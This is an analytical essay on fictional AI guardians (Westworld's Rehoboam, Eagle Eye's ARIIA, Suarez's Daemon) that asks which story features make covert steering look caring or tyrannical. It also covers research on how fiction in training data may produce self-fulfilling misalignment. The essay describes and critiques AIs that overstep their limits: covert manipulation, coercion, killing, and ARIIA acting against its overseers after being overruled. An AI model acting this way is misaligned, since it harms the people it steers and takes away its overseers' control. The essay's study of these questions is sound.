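# Hidden AI guardians shown as tyrants: Rehoboam, ARIIA and the Daemon, and what makes covert steering look like care or domination

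## Hidden guardians in fiction and the question of how they are judged

A hidden guardian is a fictional artificial intelligence that secretly steers people's lives for what it takes to be their good. Some writers portray it as a tyrant that the hero must destroy, others as a caretaker that humanity is lucky to have. Often the same act could support either portrayal. Suppose a system predicts that a man will kill himself within ten years and, without telling him, changes which jobs he is offered. One writer could have the system steer him off the night shifts that are wearing him down, and reveal this to the reader years later, when he is alive and has a daughter. Another could have him find his own file, read the prediction, and understand why every good job he ever applied for went to someone else.

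Three well-known systems come across as sinister. Rehoboam appears in the third season (2020) of *Westworld*, the HBO series by Jonathan Nolan and Lisa Joy. The magnate Engerraund Serac builds it with a business partner, hoping it will stop humanity from destroying itself. Its treatment of Caleb, a former soldier, is close to the second version above.

ARIIA is the Pentagon supercomputer in *Eagle Eye*, a 2008 film that D. J. Caruso directed from a story by Dan McDermott. When officials ignore its advice and American citizens die as a result, it uses phones, traffic lights and threats to draw strangers into a plot against the president and most of his possible successors.

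The Daemon is a program in Daniel Suarez's first novel, *Daemon*, which he self-published in 2006 and concluded with a sequel, *Freedom™*, in 2010. Matthew Sobol, a dying game designer, leaves it behind to bring about a different social order, and it starts up when his obituary appears.

### The terms

Covert steering means changing what people do or can do without their knowing it. The phrase is deliberately neutral, because each word philosophers use for such conduct carries an assumption about it.

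Paternalism is, in short, interfering with people without their consent for their own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will promote the person's welfare, interests or good. The man with the changed job offers has not consented, because he doesn't know about the changes. Whether anyone has interfered with his liberty is harder to say. The entry describes a wife who hides her own sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot take them, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty. It also describes a father who distrusts one child's money sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the first child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is unclear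 what the father has interfered with. Nobody has a legal claim to a job offer either. But a system that controls nearly all the offers a man will ever get is different from one father's will, and I expect most readers would feel the difference.

The condition about reasons matters just as much. A system that keeps a man in menial work because it has given up on him is cold rather than paternalistic, and *Westworld* allows that reading of Rehoboam.

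Manipulation has no agreed definition. Most accounts place it between rational persuasion and coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts them into those that stress bypassing a person's reason, those that stress trickery and those that stress pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in an influential account, define it as hidden influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The changed job offers look manipulative under that definition. Joseph Raz held instead that manipulation corrupts the way a person chooses among options without changing the options themselves. The job offers are not manipulative on his account, because the system reduces the man's options without touching his reasoning. ARIIA's threats against a woman's son are coercion rather than manipulation on most views.

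A person is dominated when they are subject to a power that can interfere with them at will and does not answer to those it affects, even if it never interferes. The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* sets out at length, is a slave whose well-meaning master mostly leaves him alone. The slave is better off than his neighbour with a cruel master, but he is still dominated because his master can interfere at will. Theorists disagree about what would make such power answerable. Some require effective rules that everyone concerned knows, while others require control by the affected people themselves. A guardian that nobody knows about seems to fail both tests.

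The verdict is the moral judgment of the system's conduct that a story invites, or that a reader or a language model gives. It could depend on both what happens and how the author presents it. A conduct cue is a feature of the events that affects the verdict, such as the system killing people, coercing them, or leaving them no way out. A telling cue is a feature of the presentation only, such as whose viewpoint the audience shares, the order in which facts come out, the machine's voice, or the music. For example, whether the man ever finds his file is part of the events, but whether the audience finds out before he does is part of the presentation.

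Motive doesn't fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The system's goal is a fact about the events, but audiences usually learn it from what someone tells them, and a different speaker can lead them to believe in a different motive.

### Why "the same behaviour" is hard to find

The fictional guardians that writers condemn have usually done far more harm than the ones they approve of. Comparing the two therefore rarely shows that the storytelling accounts for the different judgments, even when both secretly run people's lives. Serac has the people whom Rehoboam marks as high-risk locked up and, where possible, reconditioned. ARIIA arranges the death of the officer who tried to stop it. The Daemon's first act is to kill two programmers who had unwittingly helped to build it. Anyone can object to these systems because of the killings and imprisonment, without mentioning covert steering.

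The two versions of the job story at the start of this section also fail the test. In the kind version the system moves the man to work that suits him better, and in the cruel one it blocks every good job. Both systems use the same secrecy and prediction, but they act differently, so a reader would have a good reason to prefer the first regardless of how the story is told.

The comparison needs matched pairs of stories that differ in only one cue. To test a cue in the telling, the job story would keep the same facts about what the system knows, which offers it suppresses, why it does so and what becomes of the man, but be told once from his side and once from the side of an engineer watching over him. To test a conduct cue, the telling would stay the same and one event would change, for instance by giving the man a way to opt out. Published fiction almost never comes in such pairs. A film-maker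 who wants a frightening machine will give it a cold voice and also have it kill people, so separating the effects of the two cues takes an experiment.

### How a language model meets fiction

A language model is a program that predicts words. Developers train it by having it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a great deal of text and adjusting its internal numbers, the parameters, to improve the predictions. Pretraining is the first long stage, on general text. Midtraining is a shorter, later stage on text the developers have selected. Fine-tuning is further training on a small chosen set, often of sample conversations. A chat model acquires its assistant persona, the character developers train it to present to users, mainly during fine-tuning.

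*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the relative sizes of the training stages. Its 6.9-billion-parameter models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens and midtrained on another 50 billion. They were then fine-tuned on 2.15 million conversations, roughly 4 billion tokens over two passes, followed by 270,000 pairs of preferred and less preferred answers.

Stories can enter at any of these points, but most enter during pretraining, along with the reviews, plot summaries and forum arguments that people have written about them. For one of their comparison models, Tice and colleagues removed text that discussed AI in general or that showed intelligent non-human beings, such as HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in a bad light. Their blocklist caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. A blocklist that broad also catches news and technical writing,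 so fiction about sinister machines must be a smaller share.

Developers can also have language models write stories to their specifications for use in training, known as synthetic stories. Tice and colleagues had other models write almost 15 million synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. Some were science fiction passages and film plot summaries, and others were research papers or news articles. These documents made up about one per cent of the training text for the models that received them.

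Language models have been trained on ordinary novels for longer. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training data of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. To learn what novels contribute, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a Google model that fills in a hidden word from the words on either side of it. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of text, a quarter of it from self-published novels.

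On Wikipedia articles that neither model had seen, the Wikipedia-only model guessed slightly better, at 65 per cent against 63. Yet the model also trained on novels did consistently better on a couple of dozen words, including *you*, *she*, *him* and other personal pronouns, *know* and *want*, *could* and *would*, and *say* and *asks*. It did worse on some first names. On unseen novels it was well ahead, at 66 per cent against 54. Roland and So then examined the passages where novels had helped most, one from each of fifty authors. Every passage had several characters, and nearly all came from a turning point in the plot. Typically one character read another's intentions from a face or a gesture. When the researchers had the models generate sentences, the Wikipedia-only model produced encyclopedia entries and chart positions, while about half of the other model's output contained dialogue.

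Roland and So conclude that fiction teaches a model to produce plausible people who perceive, judge and want things. This is relevant to hidden guardians because viewpoint is a telling cue, and a model that could not keep track of who knows what would hardly respond to it. But the result is weak evidence here. BERT dates from 2018 and has no assistant persona, and each version was trained on well under a hundredth of the text that Tice and colleagues used for their own modest models. Roland and So also tested only word prediction and read samples of text; they did not ask either version to judge anyone's conduct.

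### Behaviour, verdict and expectation

Suppose a story about the man and his job offers ends with the hero destroying the system, and a model is trained on it. The model could learn at least three different things from the story.

- **The behaviour shown.** The story contains a worked example of covert steering: which data to use, which offers to suppress, how to keep the man from noticing. A model could reproduce the pattern when it finds itself in a similar position.
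- **The verdict on it.** The ending marks the system's conduct as tyranny, and a model could learn to call such conduct wrong.
- **An expectation about AIs.** The story is one more instance of a powerful machine deceiving the people in its care. A model could come to believe that this is how AIs behave.

A cautionary tale may teach a model the right verdict and the wrong expectation at once, so that it condemns covert steering whenever anyone asks about it but still predicts that an AI in charge of job offers would do it. This combination is harmless in a human reader, and is roughly what a cautionary tale is meant to produce. It may not be harmless in a model with an assistant persona, because the character the model has to play is itself an AI. Tice and colleagues call this worry self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models learn from their training text "behavioural expectations they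 then fulfill". They test for it by telling the model that it is an AI assistant and offering it two courses of action, which measures what the model predicts such an assistant will do, not how it judges the choice.

Separating the effects of behaviour, expectation and verdict in an experiment takes some care. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues used show an AI choosing an action and explain why it avoided the alternative. Because the documents contain behaviour, expectation and something close to a verdict together, a change in the trained model could come from any of them.

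### What each kind of evidence can show

Close reading can identify a story's cues and the verdict its makers seem to invite, but not whether a given cue produces that verdict, because the story exists in only one version and audiences are free to side with the machine. Comparing several stories helps a little. If a guardian that audiences are meant to approve of also lies to everyone in its care, lying alone is not enough to make a guardian seem like a tyrant. But the stories will differ in many other ways, and critics can usually find a pair that supports their thesis.

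Philosophical argument instead addresses whether the verdict is deserved. It can show that secrecy or unaccountable power is a real wrong even when the outcome is good. Only an experiment on people can settle whether audiences are responding to that wrong or to the ominous music. With matched pairs, such an experiment can isolate the effect of one cue. However, participants usually read only a few paragraphs, which may not affect anyone the way eight episodes with Caleb do.

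Researchers can run the same matched pairs on language models by the thousand and easily measure how far a judgment moves when one detail changes. These tests cannot show where the judgment came from, since a model that condemns a thinly disguised Rehoboam may have recognised *Westworld* and be repeating what its reviewers said. Only training experiments can show that stories change a model, because they let researchers train otherwise identical models with and without the stories. Even then, the finding holds only for the models and texts used, and synthetic documents tend to state their lesson far more plainly than a novel or a television series does.

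## Rehoboam in Westworld and ARIIA in Eagle Eye

Both machines have beginnings that most people would sympathise with. Engerraund Serac and his brother build Rehoboam after seeing a nuclear explosion destroy Paris, and ARIIA begins *Eagle Eye* by advising against a military strike that turns out to be a mistake. In both stories the heroes eventually shut the machine down, and the makers want the audience to side with the heroes. Most of what the two systems do in between would justify shutting them down however the story was told. But a few scenes are harder to judge, and our view of those depends heavily on how they are presented.

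### What Rehoboam does

The third season of *Westworld* takes place in the 2050s, mostly outside the theme parks whose lifelike robots, called hosts, rebelled in the first two seasons. Rehoboam belongs to the company Incite, and the public knows it exists. Caleb has heard that "the system picks the right people for the right jobs", a line that Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3* quotes from the first episode. But people don't know that the system forecasts their whole lives, including how they will die, and then opens or closes opportunities to fit those forecasts.

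Rehoboam bases its forecasts on everyone's raw personal data, which Incite fed it before there were privacy laws, according to /Film's *What Happened This Week On 'Westworld' Season 3*. The machine revises its forecasts as events happen, so its estimate of Caleb's life expectancy drops when hired killers go after him.

Flashbacks in the fifth episode, "Genre", show Serac's motive. When he was a boy, the explosion killed all of his family except his brother, Jean-Mi. The brothers decided that humanity was heading for extinction and needed a god, which they would have to build. They won the backing of the billionaire Liam Dempsey Sr. by showing that their machine could predict the stock market. While Dempsey made his billions, they used it to plan the course of the human race.

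The plans kept failing. Solomon, an earlier machine, later tells Dolores (the host who leads the revolt) and Caleb that the world collapsed in all its projections because some people didn't fit them. Serac calls these people outliers, and his own brother was one. Serac's agents abduct outliers and take them to a secret facility in Mexico, where staff try to recondition them by breaking down their memories and sense of identity. If that fails, they put them into an artificial coma. Serac sends others to war, which he calls a "wood-chipper" for outliers, as Kotaku Australia reports. The system uses successfully reconditioned outliers to catch the rest. They work as bounty hunters through Rico, an app that pays people to commit crimes, and don't know whom they are serving. Solomon credits the programme with reducing crime, hunger and want across the world.

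Serac also threatens to wreck Brazil's currency and remove its president unless the president puts down a regional movement. When Dempsey learns about the facility and wants out, Serac beats him to death and makes the death look like the result of a plane crash.

Caleb's case is more useful than any of this for judging covert steering, because for several episodes the worst the system appears to have done to him is withhold things.

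### Caleb's prediction

Dolores shows Caleb his file in the third episode, "The Absence of Field". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The file records that his mother abandoned him in a diner during her first schizophrenic episode. It also shows that he is an unmarried veteran, probably traumatised, who often visits a particular pier.
2. From this the system forecasts that he will kill himself at that pier in ten to twelve years.
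3. People who act on the forecast see no point in investing in him, so every good job goes to someone else.
4. He stays in construction work and petty crime, poor and mostly alone.
5. Those conditions make suicide more likely.

Dolores says that "by not investing, they ensure the outcome." Such a forecast can be accurate and still do great harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 in 100 men with Caleb's history would kill themselves if they found decent work, and 60 in 100 if they didn't. A system that forecasts 60 per cent and withholds the work will turn out to be right, and anyone checking its record will find nothing wrong. Yet withholding the work would have caused half of those deaths. The system's data would also never show the lower rate, because no man with that history would be given decent work.

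It is less clear whether the system intends his death. CBR says the machine will "work to ensure that outcome", which would make it something closer to a murderer. Dolores's line implies only that the system is callous, since a lender who turns a man down may ruin him without wanting to. Viewers who disagree about Rehoboam may be disagreeing about whether it intends the harm.

The treatment isn't paternalistic towards Caleb on either reading, since nobody claims that menial work is good for him. Serac's reason is the survival of the species, and he treats Caleb as a burden to be minimized. A guardian with the same file could have used it to find Caleb a doctor or a better job. The difference is in what the system does with the forecast, which is a conduct cue, and a kind voice or sad music wouldn't remove it.

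The seventh episode, "Passed Pawn", reveals that Caleb was himself an outlier. After his reconditioning he hunted others for the system, and he shot his best friend, Francis, when the app set the two men against each other. The system then made him forget it. So Serac partly caused the trauma in Caleb's file, and the system was helping to bring about what it predicted well before anyone turned him down for a job. This makes the system look worse, but it also makes the case less useful for judging covert steering, because viewers can now condemn the system for brainwashing him.

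### The release of the files

In "Genre", Dolores gets the access key of Liam Dempsey Jr., the founder's son, and sends everyone in the world their own file. Passengers on a train learn from their phones how they will die and whether the system allows them to have children. Outside, people fight and set cars on fire. The next episode shows suicides, looting, murder and a market crash. The Spool noted that bodies fall past the windows behind one character during a scene.

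All this seems to support Serac, who had told the elder Dempsey that humanity dies out in every projection where the public learns about Rehoboam. But the release doesn't only end the secrecy. It also tells billions of people, without warning, that they will die alone or go mad. Some of the panic surely comes from the contents of the files, which wouldn't exist if nobody had built the machine. The release is also an attack, and one of Dolores's copies calls well-timed information deadlier than any weapon. Nobody in the season tries telling people gradually or deleting the forecasts first, so viewers can't know whether honesty alone would have caused riots.

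The writers give the younger Dempsey both the best argument for the machine and the ugliest one. He defends secrecy by telling Caleb that society runs on hope. Caleb answers with a story about trapping rats, which drown at once in a shallow drum of water but swim for hours in a deep one, in the false hope of getting out. The Spool's *Westworld Season 3 Episode 5 Recap* quotes the exchange, in which Caleb says he would rather live in chaos than in a world Dempsey controls. Dempsey's argument has some merit, and plenty of doctors have wondered how much to tell a patient. But not long afterwards he screams that the poor and the sick are a prison for everyone else, and Ash, one of Caleb's criminal associates, shoots him.

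Kotaku Australia also noticed that everyone around Dolores and Caleb has a tragic file, except for one man who learns that his friends insult him behind his back. Barría-Rodríguez (2021), in *Westworld y el canon conservador*, reports that about half of humanity received no bad news. If he is right, the passengers are a very unrepresentative sample. If the scene had shown one contented passenger reading about a long marriage, it would have been much harder to judge, even though Rehoboam's conduct would have been the same.

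### Who was giving the orders, and what happens without the machine

For most of the season, Serac appears to be the tyrant and Rehoboam his instrument. In the finale, "Crisis Theory", the host Maeve hears the machine prompting him through an earpiece and realises that she can predict his next words. Westworld Wiki's *Crisis Theory* compares him to the hosts, who speak lines written by Delos, the company behind the parks. Serac readily admits this. He says that he has lived in chaos, and TVLine's *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap* (2020) quotes him as saying, "I choose to obey". Unlike Caleb, he knows that Rehoboam is steering him and has agreed to it.

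The discovery moves much, but not all, of the blame from Serac to Rehoboam. Dempsey had felt safe with Serac on the day of the murder because Rehoboam had forecast that Serac wouldn't hurt him. Serac explained that there are brief moments, a "bubble of agency", when a person can do something the machine hasn't foreseen. So the killing that viewers see most closely seems to have been Serac's own idea, and it's probably unfair to blame Rehoboam for it.

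Just before Maeve's discovery, Serac has Caleb ask Rehoboam what will follow if he uploads the strategy that Solomon gave him. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Ending Explained* gives the forecast as mass deaths over the next six to ten years, then population collapse, and the end of humanity within 50 to 125 years. It also explains that the strategy is to have no strategy, so Rehoboam stops and people do as they like. Caleb is appalled, but once Dolores's last memory has given him control of the system, he orders it to erase itself, saying that the rest of the world deserves the choice she gave him. He and Maeve then watch from outside as Los Angeles burns.

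The season doesn't refute Serac's claim that control prevents extinction, but its makers give reasons to doubt him. Rehoboam missed a murder its co-creator committed, and Kotaku Australia reasonably asks how a machine that fails there can foresee the fate of the world. Forecasts about populations often hold when forecasts about individuals fail. An insurer can't say which driver will crash but knows roughly how many will. Serac can't defend Rehoboam this way, because he tells Dempsey that a single agitator in a certain group will destroy the world. If one person can do that, an error about one person could make the forecast for the whole world wrong.

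Dolores objects that people do have free will, though using it is hard, according to Flicks' *Westworld episode 8 season 3 recap*. She may be right, but people can freely choose to destroy themselves. The forecast also comes from the machine that the upload would shut down, and nobody has checked the forecast independently. Still, Solomon's projections were similar, and the season ends before anyone can find out whether the forecast is right.

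Bernard, the host who has spent the season trying to stop Dolores, comes closest to correcting Serac. He says that the collapse was always going to happen and that the brothers were "just stalling it", so he disputes only how long control can work. Caleb doesn't dispute even that, and answers by talking about what people deserve. The plot leaves open whether averting a catastrophe could justify secret control.

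### A machine of the counter-revolution

Barría-Rodríguez thinks the finale goes further and confirms that humanity collapses without paternalism, visible or invisible. He searched all eight episodes for conservative political thought and found a good deal of it. In Thomas Hobbes, people owe obedience in return for protection, and Rehoboam amounts to a universal state that provides this exchange without people's knowledge. Edmund Burke held that society needs a controlling power over will and appetite, and that the less people control themselves, the more outside control they need, which Rehoboam supplies. Joseph de Maistre, who opposed the French Revolution, thought a counter-revolution should be the opposite of a revolution rather than another one in reverse. Barría-Rodríguez also connects Rico, which sets outlaws to catch outlaws, with James Madison's wish for interests to check one another.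 He concludes that Rehoboam is the "culminating machine of the counterrevolution".

He himself notes that Rehoboam is an extreme example of the grand plans drawn up from above that conservatives since Burke have distrusted, because knowledge is scattered among many people. He answers that Rehoboam works in secret and never becomes a central authority in practice. This isn't very convincing, since hiding a central planner doesn't make it any less central. He also says that the system contains outliers rather than exterminating them, which is hard to reconcile with the wood-chipper.

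His study works best as an account of what Serac believes. It is weaker as an account of what the season's makers want viewers to think, because it gives more weight to Serac's speeches and the machine's forecast than to Caleb's decision, which the final scenes treat as a victory despite the losses it brings. Still, the study shows that an attentive viewer can watch the whole season and find an argument for control in it.

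### How the season presents the machine

Some of Rehoboam's sinister air comes from the telling. The table lists the main cues of both kinds, with the scenes that carry them.

| Kind | Cue | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Withholding work because of a forecast | Caleb's repeated rejections, which Dolores explains in episode 3 |
| Conduct | No one to appeal to | Caleb asks a caller how he could become more employable and finds he is talking to a machine |
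| Conduct | Deciding who may have children | The files on the train, episode 5 |
| Conduct | Coercing governments | Serac's threats to Brazil's president, episode 5 |
| Conduct | Killing | Dempsey's murder and the outliers in the wars, episode 5 |
| Conduct | Imprisonment and reconditioning | The Mexican facility, episode 7 |
| Telling | The victim comes before the motive | Caleb's file in episode 3, Serac's childhood in episode 5 |
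| Telling | An intimate memory in the form of a record | Dolores uses the system's transcript of the day Caleb's mother left him, episode 3 |
| Telling | Which files the audience sees | The train, episode 5 |
| Telling | An unsympathetic defender | Dempsey's son at the pier, episode 5 |
| Telling | Music | A slow "Space Oddity" after the release, then the theme from *The Shining* |
| Telling | Graphics | A dark ring that marks "divergences" between scenes |
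| Telling | The name | Rehoboam was a biblical king whose harshness drove his subjects to revolt |

The machine's refusal to discuss Caleb's job prospects shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds. As TV Tropes describes the scene, he has to ask whether he is speaking to a human, and a canned answer makes it clear that he isn't. Giving him no way to appeal is part of the conduct, but the long pause before he asks is a storytelling choice.

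The ring is more ambiguous. Barría-Rodríguez reads it as an eclipse, with sun and moon in balance while the plan holds, which is how Serac talks about it. Many viewers probably saw it as a surveillance display.

The order in which the show reveals information probably matters most here. By the third episode, viewers have met Caleb and read his file but know little about Paris, and /Film's critic saw no obvious downside to Dolores's plan to bring the system down. Two episodes later, Kotaku Australia called it "quite reasonable" that two boys from a bombed city should want to save humanity from itself, while still cheering the death of Dempsey's son. After the finale, Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 3 Recap* described Serac as having "underhanded methods" and "a noble goal". These are different critics writing about different events, so the later, softer judgments may have nothing to do with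 order. Showing the Paris flashback first to half the audience would be an easy way to test this.

The timing may have mattered too. The season ran from March to May 2020, and The Spool's critic opened a review by admitting how tempting it was during the pandemic to shout at joggers without masks. The critic called the impulse to impose one's idea of the greater good both "deeply understandable" and self-destructive.

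The A.V. Club's *Secrets are revealed in an unrevealing way on Westworld* compares Serac's treatment of outliers with a scene in the 1975 film *Doc Savage: The Man of Bronze*. The hero sends the defeated villain to a hospital where doctors rewire his brain, and the film presents this as a triumph, with some mild comedy. Serac does much the same to outliers, and *Westworld* presents it as a horror. The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of how the story presents the act, although Doc Savage's prisoner has committed crimes and many outliers are only forecast to. The cheerful version disturbed the reviewer too, so for this one viewer at least, the conduct mattered more than the presentation.

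Critics liked the season less as it went on. On Rotten Tomatoes, 95 per cent of reviews were favourable for the third episode and 45 per cent for the finale. Reviewers complained mostly about rushed plotting and thin characters, and their complaints are weak evidence of whether they thought Rehoboam deserved to be switched off. Nolan had created a much friendlier secret machine in his earlier series *Person of Interest*, so he is unlikely to have treated Rehoboam harshly out of habit.

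### ARIIA is right the first time

*Eagle Eye* opens in the Pentagon. The military has found a man who may be a terrorist leader, but ARIIA, a surveillance computer still in testing, calculates that he is probably someone else and recommends calling off the strike. Callister, the secretary of defence, agrees, but the Joint Chiefs want to go ahead and the president sides with them. Suicide bombers then kill Americans in retaliation. According to the PopMatters article *Eagle Eye*, the president's decision is an obvious reference to the Bush administration, and the film-makers meant it to look reckless.

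ARIIA concludes that the executive branch must be removed before it causes more deaths. Its plan uses Operation Guillotine, a military exercise for keeping the government running after the loss of everyone in line for the presidency. ARIIA intends to cause that loss by setting off an explosive at the State of the Union address, leaving only Callister to take over.

Ethan Shaw, an air force officer who monitored ARIIA, had put a biometric lock on the operation, so ARIIA kills him in a car crash. It needs his identical twin, Jerry, who works in a copy shop, to open the lock. It fills Jerry's flat with weapons so that the FBI will arrest him, phones him with instructions, and helps him escape. It recruits Rachel Holloman, a single mother, by showing her pictures of her young son on a train and threatening to kill him.

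Jerry and Rachel know that someone is controlling them, so for much of the film this is coercion and hardly covert. But ARIIA hides what it is using them for. Without knowing it, Rachel ends up wearing the explosive as a necklace, and her son carries the trigger inside his trumpet to the Capitol, where ARIIA has had his school band moved to play for the president. ARIIA doesn't pretend that any of this is for their benefit. Like Rehoboam with Caleb, it is protecting a large group at the expense of the people it controls.

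### The argument from the Declaration

ARIIA has a legal theory, which is unusual in a machine that drops power lines on people. It tells Jerry and Rachel that it has "activated" them under a constitutional power to recruit civilians for national defence. For the killings it turns to the Declaration of Independence, which gives the people a right to alter or abolish a government that has become destructive of the ends it exists to serve. Spelled out, the argument runs:

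1. A government exists to secure people's lives and liberty.
2. The president ignored sound advice, and Americans died because of it.
3. The executive has therefore become destructive of those ends.
4. The people may abolish such a government.
5. ARIIA acts on behalf of the people.
6. So ARIIA may remove the president and his successors.

In the third step, ARIIA treats a single bad decision as proof that the whole executive is corrupt. The Declaration warns against changing a government for "light and transient causes" and justifies the colonists' actions by a long series of abuses. The fifth step is worse, because the right belongs to the people, who haven't asked ARIIA to do anything and don't know it exists. The Constitution also gives them elections and impeachment for removing a bad president. ARIIA ignores these provisions, although it cited the Constitution to conscript a shop clerk.

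ARIIA spares Callister because he agreed with it about the strike. The choice looks almost fair because they were both right. As a general rule, though, it would let a president live only as long as he took the computer's advice. The others in the line of succession would die for a decision that most of them presumably had no part in.

Purdue cyberTAP's *Eagle Eye* (2024), a short commentary by a student, describes ARIIA as so devoted to the Constitution that it will bring down the country's leaders for it, and adds that its moral reasoning goes little further than sacrificing one person to save two. The second point seems right, since a count of lives drives the plan and the founding documents serve as a pretext. But even the count is doubtful, because ARIIA would certainly kill many people in the Capitol, including a school band, to prevent deaths that a less reckless president might never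 cause.

### What the film condemns

Machine judgment alone can't explain the film's verdict on ARIIA, because the machine was right about the target and the president was wrong. Surveillance alone doesn't explain it either. An FBI agent boasts early on that he can hold Jerry for as long as he likes, whatever his rights, and PopMatters linked that scene to the Patriot Act. Yet the agent later dies a hero, and the government gives him a medal. The film-makers seem to forgive the security state as long as people run it.

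They most likely condemn ARIIA for refusing to be overruled. It does nothing wrong as an adviser. It becomes the villain when it carries out its own recommendation against the decision of the people it reports to. However, ARIIA's disobedience consists almost entirely of murder and threats, so even a viewer who thinks a machine should sometimes defy a reckless president could want ARIIA stopped.

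Suppose ARIIA, once overruled, had secretly sent its analysis to a Senate committee and done nothing else. It would still have gone behind the president's back, but nobody would have died in a car crash and no child would be carrying a detonator. Audiences who disapproved of that ARIIA would be objecting to the disobedience itself. Caruso and his writers didn't ask whether disobedience alone would be wrong, and the ending makes that question easy to overlook. Callister announces that ARIIA is out of service and advises against building another, but he leaves open what should happen the next time a president ignores good advice.

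| Kind | Cue | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Sound advice, given openly | The opening scene in the Pentagon |
| Conduct | Killing an official who stood in its way | Ethan's car crash |
| Conduct | Framing an innocent man | The weapons in Jerry's flat |
| Conduct | Threatening a child | The pictures of Rachel's son on the train |
| Conduct | Using people as unwitting weapons | The necklace and the trumpet |
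| Conduct | Planning mass murder to replace a government | The State of the Union address |
| Telling | The victims' viewpoint | Jerry and Rachel run for their lives before they learn who is calling |
| Telling | The voice | A woman's voice on the phone, calm and cold |
| Telling | Private life as a weapon | ARIIA plays Jerry his own home movies and compares him with his dead brother |
| Telling | Pace | Chases that leave little time to consider ARIIA's reasons |

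Julianne Moore voices ARIIA, uncredited, and PopMatters compared the voice to that of the ship's computer in *Alien*. When ARIIA plays the home movies, it tells Jerry, "We know about you", and then that he lacked his brother's motivation and talent. Incite's advertisement for Rehoboam uses nearly the same words, "And we know you", as a promise of help, alongside images of medicine and a spinning globe. The line can sound caring or threatening depending on who speaks and what is on the screen, though ARIIA's earlier threats to a child already make its version threatening.

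Only 27 per cent of the 181 reviews of *Eagle Eye* on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, although cinema audiences polled by CinemaScore gave the film a B+. As with *Westworld*, critics objected to the storytelling. Roger Ebert thought "preposterous" was too mild a word for the plot. PopMatters gave the film three out of ten, and its critic treated the cruellest thing ARIIA does on screen as mainly a lazy plot device, complaining that Rachel will do anything the machine demands whenever it shows her the boy, "because moms in movies are mindless".

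Steven Spielberg came up with the idea for Eagle Eye, inspired by Isaac Asimov's 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World". Asimov's computer, Multivac, also manipulates an unsuspecting young person into a dangerous plot, but its target is itself. It carries the worries of the whole human race and wants to die, and readers end up feeling sorry for it. In the film, the computer tries to kill the president, and the audience isn't expected to pity it.

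## The Daemon in Daniel Suarez's two novels

Rehoboam and ARIIA are both switched off in the end, but the Daemon survives. At the end of *Freedom™*, Pete Sebeck, a detective whom the Daemon once framed as the mastermind of its own attacks, decides that it is no threat and heads home to his family. Few readers of *Daemon* would have predicted this, because the program has killed many people by the end of that novel, and the blurb on Risingshadow describes a struggle against "a nameless, faceless enemy". Suarez keeps the same program in both books but invites readers to judge it differently in each. The pair therefore comes closer than most fiction to holding the system fixed, although the program and its followers also start to behave differently.

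Suarez got the idea for the Daemon while designing database systems for companies. In Time's *An Interview with Daniel Suarez*, he recalls noticing that an algorithm he was working on issued instructions to a thousand people. This led him to imagine bots that could do a great deal "without anybody noticing". He considered writing a white paper but doubted that anyone would read it, so he wrote a thriller.

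### A program that reads the news

In computing, a daemon is a program that runs in the background and acts at set times or when certain events occur. Sobol, the dying game designer, leaves parts of his Daemon on machines all over the internet, and the part that finds his obituary activates the others. No single machine controls the Daemon, so destroying a few of them doesn't stop it.

Suarez explained the design in 2011 to Frank Rieger, in a newspaper interview that P2P Foundation's *Daemon* reprints. He called the program "a logic tree", meaning a branching set of prepared responses. Its basic cycle is simple:

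1. The Daemon sets a task that some person has to carry out.
2. It offers that person a reward or makes a threat.
3. It scans public news feeds for signs that the task is done.
4. A report that fits sets off the next response.

The Daemon never understands what it is monitoring. Mal Warwick on Books quotes the first novel's description of it as "narrow AI", a collection of rules looking for patterns it can recognise.

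Rules of this kind work badly when something unexpected happens, so the Daemon needs people to handle the details. It finds many of them through Sobol's games, which pick out players with useful skills and personalities. Brian Gragg, an identity thief, survives a deadly test hidden in one game and becomes the operative Loki. Anji Anderson, a sacked television reporter, earns more than she ever has and helps to frame Sebeck. Charles Mosely, a convicted killer, gets out of prison with a new identity. TV Tropes' *Daemon* recounts that when he has doubts, the program warns him that it could easily send him back, perhaps labelled as a child molester. But it also grants his only request by finding his missing son and placing the boy with operatives who will raise and educate him.

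The Daemon treats companies in much the same way. In a recorded message, Sobol tells their executives that it now runs their computers, that business will carry on as before and that nobody will suspect anything. If they contact the authorities, he warns, the Daemon will wipe their data. The executives know they are under threat, but their staff and customers do not know who is steering the company.

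Recruits wear glasses that overlay the physical world with a second one and label people and things. Everyone has a level, as in an online role-playing game, and a reputation score that other members can see. Members earn credits by completing tasks. *From Parasite to Symbiont* (2025), an academic article on both novels, quotes the confirmation that one member receives after earning two thousand credits for a killing.

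Suarez told Rieger that he wrote scenes in which the Daemon failed or left a follower stuck in a hopeless loop of instructions, but cut them because they slowed the story down. He admitted that such failures would be realistic. Keeping them would have affected how readers judge the Daemon, because a program that issues death threats and can't detect its own mistakes would be frightening even with a perfect plan behind it. The published Daemon hardly ever has that problem, which makes it easier to like later on.

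### The program or its author

TV Tropes argues that the Daemon is no more evil than a spreadsheet. That seems right, though incomplete, since a branching set of rules can't want power or enjoy cruelty. If a man rigs a gun to his front door and then dies, we blame him for any shooting, not the gun. Sobol does almost the same with his mansion, where automated defences kill police officers and FBI agents. On this view, Sobol is the tyrant, using the Daemon as his weapon.

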